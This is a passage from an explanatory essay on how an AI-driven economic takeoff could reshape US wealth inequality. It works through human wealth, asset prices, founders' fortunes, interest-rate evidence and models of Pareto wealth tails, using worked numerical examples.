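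If wages go to zero, the richest household's share becomes 33.3 percent and the bottom half's becomes 2.5, though nobody's assets have changed.

The size of this effect depends on when wages end and on the interest rate. If wages stop after T years, the formula becomes

**human wealth = w × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r**

The next table keeps the prices of all other assets fixed.

| Expected wages | Discount rate | Total human wealth | Richest household's share | Bottom half's share |
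|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last forever | 3% | 2,000 | 8.5% | 39.0% |
| Last forever | 6.7% | 900 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Last forever | 20% | 300 | 22.6% | 18.3% |
| End in ten years | 6.7% | 428 | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| End now | any | 0 | 33.3% | 2.5% |

Human wealth falls by more than half as soon as people know that wages will end in ten years, even if everyone still has a job. In the third row, human wealth falls to a third of what it was even though wages continue forever, because a higher interest rate makes distant income worth less today. A takeoff would probably raise interest rates, so it could reduce the value of future work relative to assets before it reduced anyone's pay. Wage growth would offset some of this.

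Human wealth differs from other wealth in that people cannot sell it or leave it to their children, can borrow only a little against it, and have to work to collect it. Retired people have almost none. Real earnings are also far less equal than in the example. According to Kuhn and Ríos-Rull, the top 1 percent of earners receive 18 percent of all earnings. If the richest household in the example received 18 percent of wages, it would have 24 percent of all wealth, including human wealth, before the takeoff, and the end of wages would raise its share by 9 percentage points instead of 19. That assumption is extreme because the highest earners and the wealthiest households are not all the same people, so the real increase should be between 9 and 19 points.

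Nearly all of the poorest families' wealth is human wealth. Bureaucracy Times reports that the median family in the poorest quarter had a net worth of only $1,700 in the 2025 survey. That is about a week's income for the median family overall. A tenfold rise in the value of such a poor family's assets would not come close to replacing a wage.

### Disagreements about the starting point

The record share of 32.5 percent is partly a forecast, because the Federal Reserve last fitted the accounts to its 2022 survey and has extrapolated every quarter since. The 2025 survey, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), came out in October, after the latest accounts, and its summary describes wealth inequality as "little changed" since 2022. The two sources may be compatible, because much of the rise in the accounts is very recent. *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts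 the share at 30.8 percent in early 2025, the year of the survey interviews. The 32.5 percent figure could still be revised, and may no longer be a record, once the Federal Reserve adds the new survey to the accounts.

The survey and the accounts also differ in what they count. The survey leaves out traditional pensions, in which an employer promises a fixed income for life, while the accounts include them. These pensions are spread widely: the top 0.1 percent hold 1.6 percent of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the rest of the top 1 percent hold 5.0 percent, according to the series for that group. If such pensions are worth a tenth as much as all other wealth, including them would lower the survey's top 1 percent share from 35 percent to 32.4. The survey also excludes the 400 richest Americans on the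 Forbes list, to protect their anonymity. If they own 3 percent as much as everyone else combined, including them would raise the top 1 percent's share from 35 percent to almost 37.

Economists also disagree about how to infer people's wealth from the income on their tax returns. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman assumed that everyone earns the same return on a given kind of asset. If the country's bonds are worth 15 times the interest they pay, their method multiplies each person's interest by 15. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick objected that rich people tend to earn higher returns within the same kind of asset, so this method can overstate how much rich people own. They estimate lower top wealth shares than Saez and Zucman do.

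In the example, suppose the richest household earns 10 percent on its 50 of other assets, while everyone else earns 6 percent on theirs. The average is still 6.7 percent. Multiplying the richest household's income of 5 by 15 gives 75 instead of the correct 50. This raises its estimated share of all wealth to 37.5 percent, above the true share of 33.3 percent.

A takeoff could increase this error by widening the gap in returns. It could also produce the opposite error, because a young AI company that pays no dividends adds nothing to its owners' taxable income until they sell. Zwick sees a related weakness in the Federal Reserve's accounts, which assume that every group holds the same mix of shares. Osmonbekov reports that the accounts therefore cannot show whether the top 0.1 percent own more AI companies than the rest of the top 1 percent do. If they do, the accounts have probably understated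 how fast the wealth gap between the top 0.1 percent and everyone else has widened since 2022.

Public pensions make a bigger difference than any of this. Neither the survey nor the accounts include Social Security, the US public pension. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin argue that wealth should include it, and find that with it included, top shares have changed little over the past three decades. If public pension rights in the example are worth 150, a quarter of ordinary wealth, and are split equally among households, the richest household's share of the total falls from 33.3 to 26.9 percent and the bottom half's rises from 2.5 to 12.0 percent. Most of what the bottom half owns is then a claim on the government.

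A takeoff might weaken that claim. Social Security bases a new pension on the worker's past earnings, adjusted for growth in the average wage. Once a person is old enough to collect, the pension rises with prices instead. A fall in wages would therefore hurt future pensioners more than current ones. If 100 of the 150 in the example belongs to people still working and the average wage halves, their rights fall to 50 and the total falls to 100. If that total is still spread equally, the richest household's share becomes 28.7 percent and the bottom half's becomes 9.3 percent.

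The formula could also leave the system owing more in pensions than it collects. If machines took most jobs but pay held up in those that remained, the average wage might not fall. The pension rights that workers had already earned would keep their value on paper, while the payroll taxes that fund them shrank. The pensions would then depend on whether the government was willing to pay for them from other taxes.

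Pension rights are better left out when working out how fortunes grow, because nobody can sell them or reinvest them at a higher return. The right starting share for the richest household is therefore 33.3 percent. But when judging whether people could live without wages, these rights may matter more than everything else the bottom half owns.

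## Tracing the first gains through asset prices and new companies

Share prices depend mostly on profits that are many years away, so a takeoff could change who is wealthy long before it raised output. If a share's dividend grows 2 percent a year and investors require a 7 percent return, about 62 percent of its price comes from dividends more than ten years away. If investors came to expect those later dividends to be 4.2 times as large, and still required 7 percent, the price would triple at once.

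In the example economy, if share prices tripled and other assets kept their value, total wealth would double from 600 to 1,200. The richest household holds three-quarters of its wealth in company shares, so its wealth would grow from 200 to 500, and its portion of the total would rise from 33.3 to 41.7 percent. The bottom half's wealth would grow from 15 to 21, but its portion would fall from 2.5 to about 1.8 percent. These changes would happen without anyone saving more or building anything. Because the richest household owns half of all company shares, higher share prices alone could never raise its portion of total wealth above 50 percent.

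### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Share prices might also fall. For a dividend that grows at a steady rate forever,

**price = next year's dividend / (r − g)**

where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of the dividend. A takeoff would raise g, but it would probably raise r as well. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so assets must offer a higher return before anyone will hold them. Suppose r = 3% + 2g. With growth of 2 percent, investors require 7 percent and the price is 20 times the dividend. With growth of 6 percent they require 15 percent and the price is only 11 times the dividend, so shares lose 44 percent of their value on good news about growth.

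The result depends on the 2 in that rule, which makes r rise by two percentage points for each point that g rises. If r rose by only half a point, as in r = 6% + 0.5g, the price would rise from 20 to 33 times the dividend. Economists call the inverse of the multiplier on g the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. It measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If this elasticity is below 1, faster growth lowers average share prices.

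*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) stresses how uncertain this elasticity is. One sentence of the draft reverses the condition, though its numerical example is right. The paper compares growth forecasts with real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, and some of its estimates imply that rates rise by 0.63 to 0.82 percentage points for each extra point of expected growth. Starting from a price of 20 times dividends, growth of 6 percent would then raise the price to between 23 and 28 times dividends. But the paper also cites a study of mortgage borrowers that puts the elasticity at 0.1, which would cut the price to about 2.4 times dividends. The first estimates seem more relevant because they come directly from interest rates, though growth forecasts explained little of the movement in those rates.

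The top wealth share depends on how stock prices move relative to the prices of other assets. In the last row of the table, other assets pay a fixed income forever and lose 53 percent of their value when r rises from 7 to 15 percent.

| Change in prices | Company shares | Other assets | Richest household | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| Company shares triple | 900 | 300 | 41.7% | 1.8% |
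| Company shares fall 44% | 167 | 300 | 28.6% | 2.9% |
| Company shares fall 44%, other assets 53% | 167 | 140 | 34.8% | 2.4% |

In that last case the richest household loses nearly half its wealth and still ends up with a larger part of the total.

Dividends would have to rise 5.4-fold for shares to triple, because the higher required return lowers the multiple. That would be difficult for the average company but is more plausible for a few AI companies whose profits grow much faster than the economy. A takeoff could therefore raise their share prices while lowering most others.

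Chow and colleagues give further reasons why share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. If AI caused human extinction, shares would be worth nothing. Even if it didn't, AI companies might not keep their profits, since a government could seize them or a company could commit to giving them away, as OpenAI did when it capped its investors' returns. The winning company might also not be publicly traded. Land and commodities could become far more valuable if machines can replace workers but not natural resources, but higher real interest rates would also hold down their prices.

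### What interest rates show so far

Interest rates are a cleaner signal, according to Chow and colleagues, because hopes of rapid growth and fears of extinction should both raise them. They estimate that real rates rise by 0.63 to 0.82 points for each point of expected growth. A rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would therefore add 18 to 23 points, if the relationship held so far outside past experience. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what a confident forecast of a takeoff would produce. A small chance of a takeoff would be much harder to detect in rates. The nominal ten-year rate has since passed 5.30 percent, but it includes expected inflation, which an oil shock was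 pushing up at the time.

Bond yields have also fallen after AI news, although expectations of faster growth would normally raise them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this would mean that each release slightly lowered expected growth or made an extreme outcome seem less likely.

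Another explanation is that investors expect AI's gains to go to wealthy people, who save much of what they receive. Those people would then want more safe assets, and interest rates would fall even though expected growth had risen. Andrews and Farboodi mention a finding by Björkegren that fits this explanation quite well. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The profits from a closed model go to its owners, while an open one spreads more of the benefit among users. Andrews and Farboodi's data cannot show which explanation is right, so it remains unclear whether AI raises or lowers r. If rates fell, bonds and houses would gain value along with stocks, and the top wealth share would rise less than in the simple tripling.

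### Gains that nobody sells

A rise in wealth does not always leave its owner better off. If r falls from 7 to 5 percent while growth stays at 2 percent, a share's price rises from 20 to 33 times its dividend. An owner who never sells receives the same dividends as before. An owner who sells could spend more, but the buyer would have to give up the same amount. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, makes the same point about capital owners as a group, whose gains "free no resources for consumption".

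Wealth and future income can even move in opposite directions. In the case where faster growth cut share prices by 44 percent, an owner who kept the shares would receive dividends 78 percent higher after 15 years than with slow growth. Wealth statistics would show a heavy loss for this owner despite the higher dividends to come. A household that had to sell early, perhaps because it had lost its wages, would be worse off because it would sell at the lower price and miss those dividends.

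Unsold gains still matter if a household's wealth on a given date determines what it receives later. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's portion of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. A high share price on that date would give shareholders a larger permanent claim on that labour. The model implies substantially higher interest rates beforehand, as households compete to build wealth before the technology arrives. Owners can also borrow against unsold shares, and founders can vote with theirs.

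So far, Americans seem to have spent little of their gains. Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, report that household wealth rose by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 and that household shareholdings, including those in retirement accounts, grew from $63 trillion to $74 trillion. They cite Federal Reserve research estimating that people spend about one extra cent for each dollar they gain in the stock market. On that estimate, an $11 trillion gain would add about $110 billion a year to spending. The gain was very uneven. If the top 1 percent own 45 percent of all company shares, including those in retirement plans, as estimated earlier, they gained almost $5 trillion, or about $3.5 million per household.

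### Founders and the companies they displace

A large diversified fortune gains only about as much as the market, so higher prices for existing shares cannot explain the fastest-growing fortunes at the top. Founders can gain far more because they keep most of their wealth in one company. Suppose 1,000 people each put $1 into their own business, and 999 businesses fail while one becomes worth $2,000. The average return is 100 percent. If these people had pooled their money, each would now have $2, but instead one person has $2,000 and the others have nothing.

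*Rapid Dynamics of Top Wealth Shares and Self-Made Fortunes* (Atkeson and Irie, 2022) models each family's wealth as growing at a partly random rate. In this model, the top of the distribution changes shape quickly only if new fortunes appear quickly, and matching US data requires a few families to bear a great deal of risk in their own companies. Atkeson and Irie's earlier paper, *Understanding 100 Years of the Evolution of Top Wealth Shares in the U.S.* (2020), finds that such companies also move many families down the wealth distribution, and that much depends on when founders diversify. The top share can therefore rise even as many of the people at the top are replaced. This turnover would not help most households, because their chance of founding such a company is tiny.

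New companies can also take business from old ones. Suppose one of the 49 middle households in the example founds an AI company that becomes worth 300, while the older companies fall in value from 300 to 200. The stock market has risen from 300 to 500, but everyone who held shares in the older companies has lost money. The founder now has 38 percent of all wealth. The share held by the previously richest household has fallen from 33 percent to 19 percent, and the bottom half's share has fallen from 2.5 percent to 1.8 percent, even though it sold nothing.

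An index fund does not protect its owners when new companies displace old ones, because it buys the new companies only after they have become valuable. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020) argue in *Left Behind* that even shareholders in an innovating company miss some of the gain, because part of it goes to the innovators, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have not yet had. An investor can buy shares in a company today but not in the start-up that one of its engineers will leave to found in five years. In an earlier model by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, investors likewise cannot insure themselves by buying the companies that will displace today's, because those companies may not exist yet.

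*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies this idea to AI. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything but the preface.) The model's typical investor cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies. Each year there is a small chance that a sudden AI advance raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the investor's portion of it, so the investor consumes 25 percent less. Dividends from listed AI companies would then more than triple, so shares in them partly insure the investor against the loss. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, investors pay roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends.

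If Chen is right, investors may pay a high price for AI shares to protect themselves against losing their jobs, even if they don't expect high average profits. That protection is expensive for people who do not already own the shares, and the households with the most to lose from automation can afford the least of it.

### Who could buy AI companies before they listed

Founders and early employees of AI companies received shares when they started or joined them. Venture funds, large technology companies and state investment funds bought stakes later, at prices that rose with each round. US law has long limited most private share sales to institutions and people who are already fairly rich, which left small savers with indirect stakes through listed companies.

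In the example, letting more rich households invest early would change who gained without spreading the gains far. If the household that used to be richest had bought a third of the new AI company at the start for almost nothing, it would have 31 percent of all wealth and the founder would have 26 percent, for a combined share that is still 57 percent. If the bottom half had instead bought shares on the day of listing, it would have paid the full price and shared only in later gains or losses.

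SpaceX's stock market listing shows how much value can build up before the public can buy shares. The company, which owns xAI, began trading on 12 June 2026 and closed its first day up 19.2 percent. Axios' *The first trillionaire* (2026) valued Elon Musk's stake at $1.03 trillion at that price, and at $1.37 trillion with his Tesla shares included. The combined figure equals 0.7 percent of all US household wealth, or about 30 percent of what the poorer half of the country owns. Only about $166 billion of the SpaceX stake's value came from the first day's rise, so most of it existed at the offer price, before the public could trade.

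National figures show a similar but weaker pattern. The top 1 percent held 31.7 percent of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in that share mainly to three years of stock market gains, an explanation Emmanuel Saez also gave to CT Mirror. The share has since reached 32.5 percent. These figures don't isolate AI's effect from other influences on share prices, but they show that rising asset prices can shift wealth toward the richest while the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

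### A boom that might sustain itself

People usually ask whether high AI share prices are justified or a bubble. Caballero argues that prices can be too high and still leave something permanent behind. In his model, AI equipment does work that people used to do, and its income goes to owners who become keener to save as they get richer. In the long run the interest rate settles at

**interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)**

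where W is owners' wealth, θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake, and ρ is the rate they would require without that wish. If ρ is 6 percent, the rate is 4 percent when θW is 0.5 and 2 percent when θW is 2. The economy can therefore settle with little equipment and high returns, or with a lot of equipment and low returns.

Investors with accurate beliefs would never move the economy from the first state to the second, because the extra equipment pays well enough only once owners are rich enough to accept a low return. Excessive optimism can move it there. Investors expect an extra return that doesn't exist and bid up companies, which then build more equipment. Interest rates rise during the boom as firms compete for funds. The mistaken belief fades as results come in. If investors initially expect an extra 4 percent and that figure halves in two years, it falls to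 1 percent after six. If the economy has passed a threshold by then, prices fall but the equipment remains and its stock keeps growing. Otherwise, prices collapse and the economy gradually returns to the first state.

A boom of this kind would raise the richest household's share of wealth, but only part of the gain would last. Suppose companies in the example use their profits to increase their equipment by half, while the price of equipment doubles. The total value of company shares triples to 900, and the richest household has 41.7 percent of all wealth. When the price of equipment returns to normal, the shares are worth 450 and the household has 36.7 percent. It keeps 3.3 of the 8.3 percentage points it gained in the boom.

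Caballero does not fit the model to data, so the model shows that such a path is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. AI equipment may also fit the model poorly because chips lose their value so quickly, while power stations and buildings would outlast a crash much better. Wages never fall in the model because companies add ordinary equipment along with AI, which other models of automation do not guarantee.

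Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the boom is simply a bubble. He points to AI companies that are short of cash, a price war among them, strain in private lending to software firms and data centres, and rising energy costs and interest rates. He also expects AI to do little for productivity, which is now his weakest point, given how much AI systems can already do. The price war is a stronger argument because competition could give customers most of the benefit and leave investors with poor returns even during a takeoff.

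Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. They infer that the companies expect very fast growth, since they risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match the investment. The spending is evidence of what the companies' managers believe, but they can be wrong.

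### Telling lasting gains from temporary ones

Share prices can rise because profits rise or because investors pay more for each dollar of profit, a ratio called the multiple. If shares triple because profits double and the multiple rises by half, a return to the old multiple leaves them at twice their original value. The richest household then has 38.9 percent of wealth instead of 41.7 percent. For multiples to have stayed constant during the 17 percent jump in American shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, profits would have had to rise 17 percent in those three months. Even a gain backed by profits can fade if rivals later force companies to charge less, so several years of high margins are better evidence of a lasting gain than one year.

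Past booms give some reason to expect that the widening wealth gap within the top 1 percent will partly reverse. According to Osmonbekov, the average household in the top 0.1 percent has 7.7 times the wealth of the average household in the rest of the top 1 percent, the highest ratio since the data began in 1989. The ratio was 6.5 in early 1998, during the dot-com boom, and had fallen to about 5 by early 2003. Eric Zwick thinks the present gap may also come from particular shocks rather than a deep change in the economy.

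But a temporary price rise can produce a permanent gain for someone who sells in time. Suppose company shares in the example triple and then fall back to their original price. At the peak, the richest household sells a fifth of its shares to the 49 middle households in exchange for 90 of their other assets. After the crash it has 260 out of 600, or 43.3 percent, a larger percentage than it had at the peak. The middle households have lost 60, even though every price is back where it started. Sales by founders and early investors are therefore worth tracking separately from share prices, especially if the buyers are pension savers whose funds must buy whatever enters the index.

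## Calculating how fortunes grow apart over time

A jump in share prices happens once. After that, the distribution of wealth changes only if some fortunes keep growing faster than others. A fortune that grows 1 percent a year faster than the rest doubles relative to them in about 70 years, and one that grows 5 percent faster doubles in about 14. We therefore need to know why growth rates differ and what keeps the gaps between fortunes from widening forever.

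Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, study both questions in a model of automation. In its simplest version every household earns a wage and gets the same return, r, on its assets. Households compare r with their impatience, ρ, which is the return at which they would keep their spending constant. Their wealth, including human wealth, then grows each year at the rate

**G = (r − ρ) / σ**

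Here σ measures how unwilling people are to shift spending from one year to another, not the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It corresponds to the 2 in the earlier rule r = 3% + 2g. If ρ is 3 percent and σ is 2, a return of 7 percent makes wealth grow by 2 percent a year.

Each year, a household in the model has a chance p of losing all its assets, which could represent a failed business, a spending spree or a death without heirs. After a loss, the household still earns its wage and starts again with no assets. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5 percent, so a fortune lasts 22 years on average.

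### Deriving the Pareto tail

These assumptions are enough to produce a Pareto tail. The fraction of households that have gone at least t years without a loss is e^(−pt). A household that has gone exactly t years has wealth of x₀ × e^(Gt), where x₀ is the human wealth it started from. To be richer than some level x, it must have lasted at least ln(x/x₀)/G years. Putting that number of years into the first expression gives

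**fraction of households richer than x = (x/x₀)^(−p/G)**

This is a fixed power of x, as a Pareto tail requires. Tail inequality is the inverse of that power, G/p, or how fast fortunes grow relative to how often people lose them.

The next step is to find G. Suppose for now that the economy does not grow, so total assets, K, stay constant and new saving exactly replaces what households lose. Each household adds G times its assets and human wealth, so together they add G × (K + H), where H is everyone's human wealth. They lose pK. Setting the two equal gives

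**G / p = K / (K + H) = α**

Assets earn r, and human wealth is wages divided by r. The fraction K/(K + H) is therefore also the share of income that goes to capital after depreciation, the net capital share α. So tail inequality equals the net capital share. And because G is (r − ρ)/σ, the return exceeds impatience by

**r − ρ = pσα**

In the example economy, assets are 600 and human wealth is 900, so α is 0.4, the same as the capital share. The table below uses a p of 4.5 percent, a σ of 2 and a ρ of 3.1 percent, which reproduces the example's starting return of 6.7 percent. The last column assumes a pure Pareto distribution, in which the richest 1 percent own 0.01^(1−η) of the total when tail inequality is η. The capital shares of 68 and 81 percent are the earlier results for a tenfold rise in capital with elasticities of substitution of 2 and 5.

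| Net capital share | Return | Yearly growth of a surviving fortune | Top 1 percent's share, including human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 6% |
| 68% | 9.2% | 3.1% | 23% |
| 81% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 42% |
| 95% | 11.6% | 4.3% | 79% |

The top share in the first row is too low because the model has no differences in returns. The richest household in the example has 13.9 percent of all wealth when human wealth is included, more than twice the model's figure. The increase in the top share down the column is more informative. Going from 40 to 68 percent adds 17 points, while the much smaller step from 81 to 95 percent adds 37.

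### Why automation raises the return

In the textbook growth model, automation cannot raise the return on capital for long. The model represents everyone as a single household that lives forever. When automation makes capital more useful, the return r rises above ρ, the rate at which the household discounts the future. The household then saves more, and capital accumulates until r falls back to ρ.

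When households can lose their fortunes, some are always rebuilding from wages alone, and the return on capital, r, has to stay above the discount rate, ρ, to make rebuilding worthwhile. The more capital the economy uses relative to wages, the faster these households have to rebuild, and the higher r must be.

This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which a capital share of 68 percent came with a return of only 3.9 percent, because that calculation added capital regardless of whether households would want to keep it. With the preferences assumed here, they would let the stock shrink unless better technology raised the return on each machine to 9.2 percent.

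A higher return also affects wages, because the gains from automation have to go either to workers or to owners:

**productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of renting capital**

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent and capital receives 34.5 percent of income. In the textbook model, the cost of renting capital eventually returns to its original level, so wages rise by 3.8 percent. If that cost rises by 10 percent, capital owners receive more than the entire productivity gain and wages fall by about 1.5 percent. An increase of about one percentage point in the return on capital is enough to raise the rental cost by 10 percent, so a modest change in returns can determine whether workers gain.

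### What r − g leaves out

Piketty explained rising wealth inequality by comparing r, the return on wealth, with g, the growth rate of the economy. If someone reinvests the whole return, their fortune grows relative to the economy at r − g. With a return of 6.7 percent and growth of 2 percent, it doubles relative to the economy about every 15 years. But rich people also spend some of their return. If the richest household in the example spent 4.7 percent of its wealth each year, which is 9.4 in the example's units, its fortune would only keep pace with the economy.

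Moll and colleagues work out how much people would choose to spend. In a growing economy, the return becomes

**r = ρ + σg + pσα**

where α now also leaves out the capital income that people must reinvest for capital to keep up with output. A surviving fortune grows at (r − ρ)/σ, which equals g + pα. It therefore gains on the economy by pα a year, whatever g is.

Suppose growth rises from 2 to 30 percent while α stays the same. If σ is 2, the return rises by 56 percentage points and r − g rises by 28, but surviving fortunes pull ahead no faster than before, because their owners also spend more. In this model, a takeoff widens wealth gaps only by raising the capital share, so a forecast based on r − g alone would greatly overstate how much they widen.

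The relevant measure is r − ρ − σg, which Moll and colleagues call the return gap. It equals r − g only if σ is 1 and people have no impatience (ρ = 0), in which case they reinvest everything.

### Applying the model to the United States

The simple version produces too little inequality to match American data. In the paper's calibration for 1980, capital is worth three times yearly output and earns a 6.5 percent return. Subtracting 1.5 percent growth leaves a 5 percent return, which equals 15 percent of output, while wages equal 65.5 percent. Capital's net share of the two combined is 0.19, whereas the tail inequality of income was 0.54.

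Moll and colleagues close this gap by adding risk. In the fuller version of their model, only 6.6 percent of households can own business capital, and everyone else holds safe bonds. The return on business capital varies at random between owners, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percent a year. Some owners have many good years in a row, which makes the tail much thicker.

They choose these values to match 1980 and then automate routine jobs in the model until the gross capital share has risen from 34.5 to 42.8 percent, its level in 2014. Tail inequality of income rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is about 75 percent of the measured increase. The top 1 percent's share of income rises from 12 to 20 percent under the pure Pareto rule. Real wages fall by 10 percent for workers at the 25th percentile, while the incomes of the top 0.1 percent rise by 55 percent.

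Fortunes grow apart mostly because capital ownership becomes more concentrated. The rich also gain when national income shifts from labour to capital, because they receive a larger share of capital income, but this explains very little of the divergence. In 1980 the 1 percent of Americans with the highest incomes received 15.3 percent of capital income and 8.3 percent of labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would therefore have raised their share of total income by only 0.07 points, whereas it rose by 10 points between 1980 and 2012.

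The paper's evidence on returns fits this account. Safe interest rates fell by 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, while the return on business capital rose by 1 to 2 points. Rich investors often borrow to own more business capital, so lower interest rates help them. An investor who has $100, borrows $30 at 2 percent and earns 7 percent on the full $130 makes $8.50 after interest. If the borrowing rate falls to 1 percent, they make $8.80. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return gap has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points since 1980, more than the 1.2 points in their calibration.

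The 75 percent figure still deserves some scepticism. In the calibration, automation accounts for the entire fall in the labour share, but higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on the top of the distribution. The model also produces a tail inequality of 0.65 only after the economy has fully adjusted, which could take much longer than the 34 years in question. Wealth and income have the same tail inequality in the model, so matching the model to income data makes wealth too equal. Applying the Pareto rule to the Federal Reserve's figures for the top 0.1 and top 1 percent gives a tail inequality of 0.66 for American wealth today, or 0.73 using the top 0.1 percent's share of total wealth.

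### When almost nothing goes to wages

The top 1 percent would own 63 percent of all wealth at a tail inequality of 0.9, and 95 percent at 0.99. The model breaks down before α reaches 1, so it does not imply that full automation would give all wealth to a handful of people.

The Pareto tail settles into a stable shape only because households that lose everything can rebuild from their wages. Without wages, those households would stay at zero, and if p remained at 4.5 percent, half of all households would have nothing after 15 years and 99 percent would have nothing after a century. Each surviving fortune would outgrow total wealth by 4.5 percent a year, and inequality would never stop rising. The fuller version's approximate formula makes tail inequality about 4.4 times the net capital share, so tail inequality reaches 1, where total wealth would be infinite, at a capital share of only 23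 percent. Moll and colleagues derived the formula for small capital shares, so it is unsuitable for a takeoff.

There is also no good reason to think p would stay the same. People who could never earn their money back would probably guard it more carefully, which would lower p. Trammell expects families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance quickly. A faster turnover of companies would raise p. In the model, a lower p does not make the final distribution more equal, because savers then accept a lower return, but the distribution takes longer to reach its final state. Any income that people receive without owning assets, such as a payment from the state, would let households start again, as wages do now.

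The model is therefore most useful while wages are still a substantial part of income. For an economy close to full automation, tracking the growth of particular fortunes is safer than assuming a stable distribution of wealth.

### Unequal returns

Some people earn higher returns year after year, whereas in Moll and colleagues' model one business owner does better than another only because of luck. The best evidence comes from Norway, where a wealth tax requires people to report what they own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses 12 years of tax records covering the whole population, including owners of private businesses.

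They found an average real return of 3.8 percent, weighted by wealth. The return at the 90th percentile of wealth was 18 percentage points higher than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. That gap is too large to apply to the very rich and the comfortable, because some of it reflects expensive debt at the bottom, where people with negative net worth had negative returns on average. But among people with positive wealth, returns still rose steadily with wealth, and fastest at the very top.

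Persistent differences in returns matter most over the long run. Observable characteristics, such as how much risk people took and how rich they already were, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a fixed effect for each person, which captures whatever stays the same about them, raised this to half. These personal effects had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If two investors start with the same amount and reinvest everything, the one who earns 8.8 percent a year will have about four times as much after 30 years as the one who earns 3.8 percent.

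The cause of these differences affects how long they would last in a takeoff. In an earlier study, Bach, Calvet and Sodini attributed the higher returns of the rich mostly to their taking more risk. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk is important, but they found persistent differences even in fully state-insured bank deposits, where risk should not matter. They suggest that some people are better informed or more likely to move their money. The persistent differences between individuals were largest for private businesses, which suggests that some people are better at running a company. AI could make both advantages less valuable by managing savings and running companies itself.

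Returns were also correlated between parents and children, though less so at the top. In a model by Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu, which Fagereng and colleagues discuss, each household draws one return on its wealth and another on its skills, and passes some of both to the next generation. The thick upper tail of the wealth distribution comes from differences in returns to wealth rather than in earnings, because a high return multiplies a fortune while high earnings only add to it. The end of wages would thus remove inequality in earnings, which contributes little to the largest fortunes, and leave the differences in returns to wealth, which contribute most.

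### Unequal saving

If a household lives entirely on its returns, its wealth grows at the rate of return times the fraction of the return it saves. At a 5 percent return, the wealth of a household that saves 90 percent of it grows by 4.5 percent a year, and that of a household that saves 70 percent grows by 3.5 percent. At a 30 percent return, the same saving rates give growth of 27 and 21 percent, so the gap widens from 1 percentage point to 6.

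Today this kind of divergence partly corrects itself, because the extra capital lowers returns and raises wages. Moll and colleagues point out that automation could strengthen the downward pressure on returns by moving income towards people who save more. Trammell expects full automation to end the correction, so persistent savers would pull further ahead for as long as they kept saving more.

Trammell doubts that inequality would stabilise after full automation, because people would save at different rates and earn different returns. The point about saving assumes only that some people will keep saving more than others, for whatever reason, as the rich historically have. Even if tax rates, saving and returns were all equal and nobody's wealth suffered a shock, the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

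The main argument that larger fortunes earn higher returns is that some investments have fixed costs, which large investors can spread over more money. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. At present, some people who were not rich become so by founding companies, which limits how long old fortunes can dominate. Trammell expects this turnover to end once machines, which already have owners, do the work of entrepreneurs.

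That last step doesn't seem to follow. Somebody would still have to decide which machine entrepreneurs to fund, and established owners could back the wrong ones. The richest people could keep changing even if nobody without capital could join them.

### The Kelly rule

Even among people with equal savings and the same choice of investments, fortunes would grow apart if some took more risk than others. An investor who follows the Kelly rule risks the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is roughly the amount that maximises its typical long-run growth.

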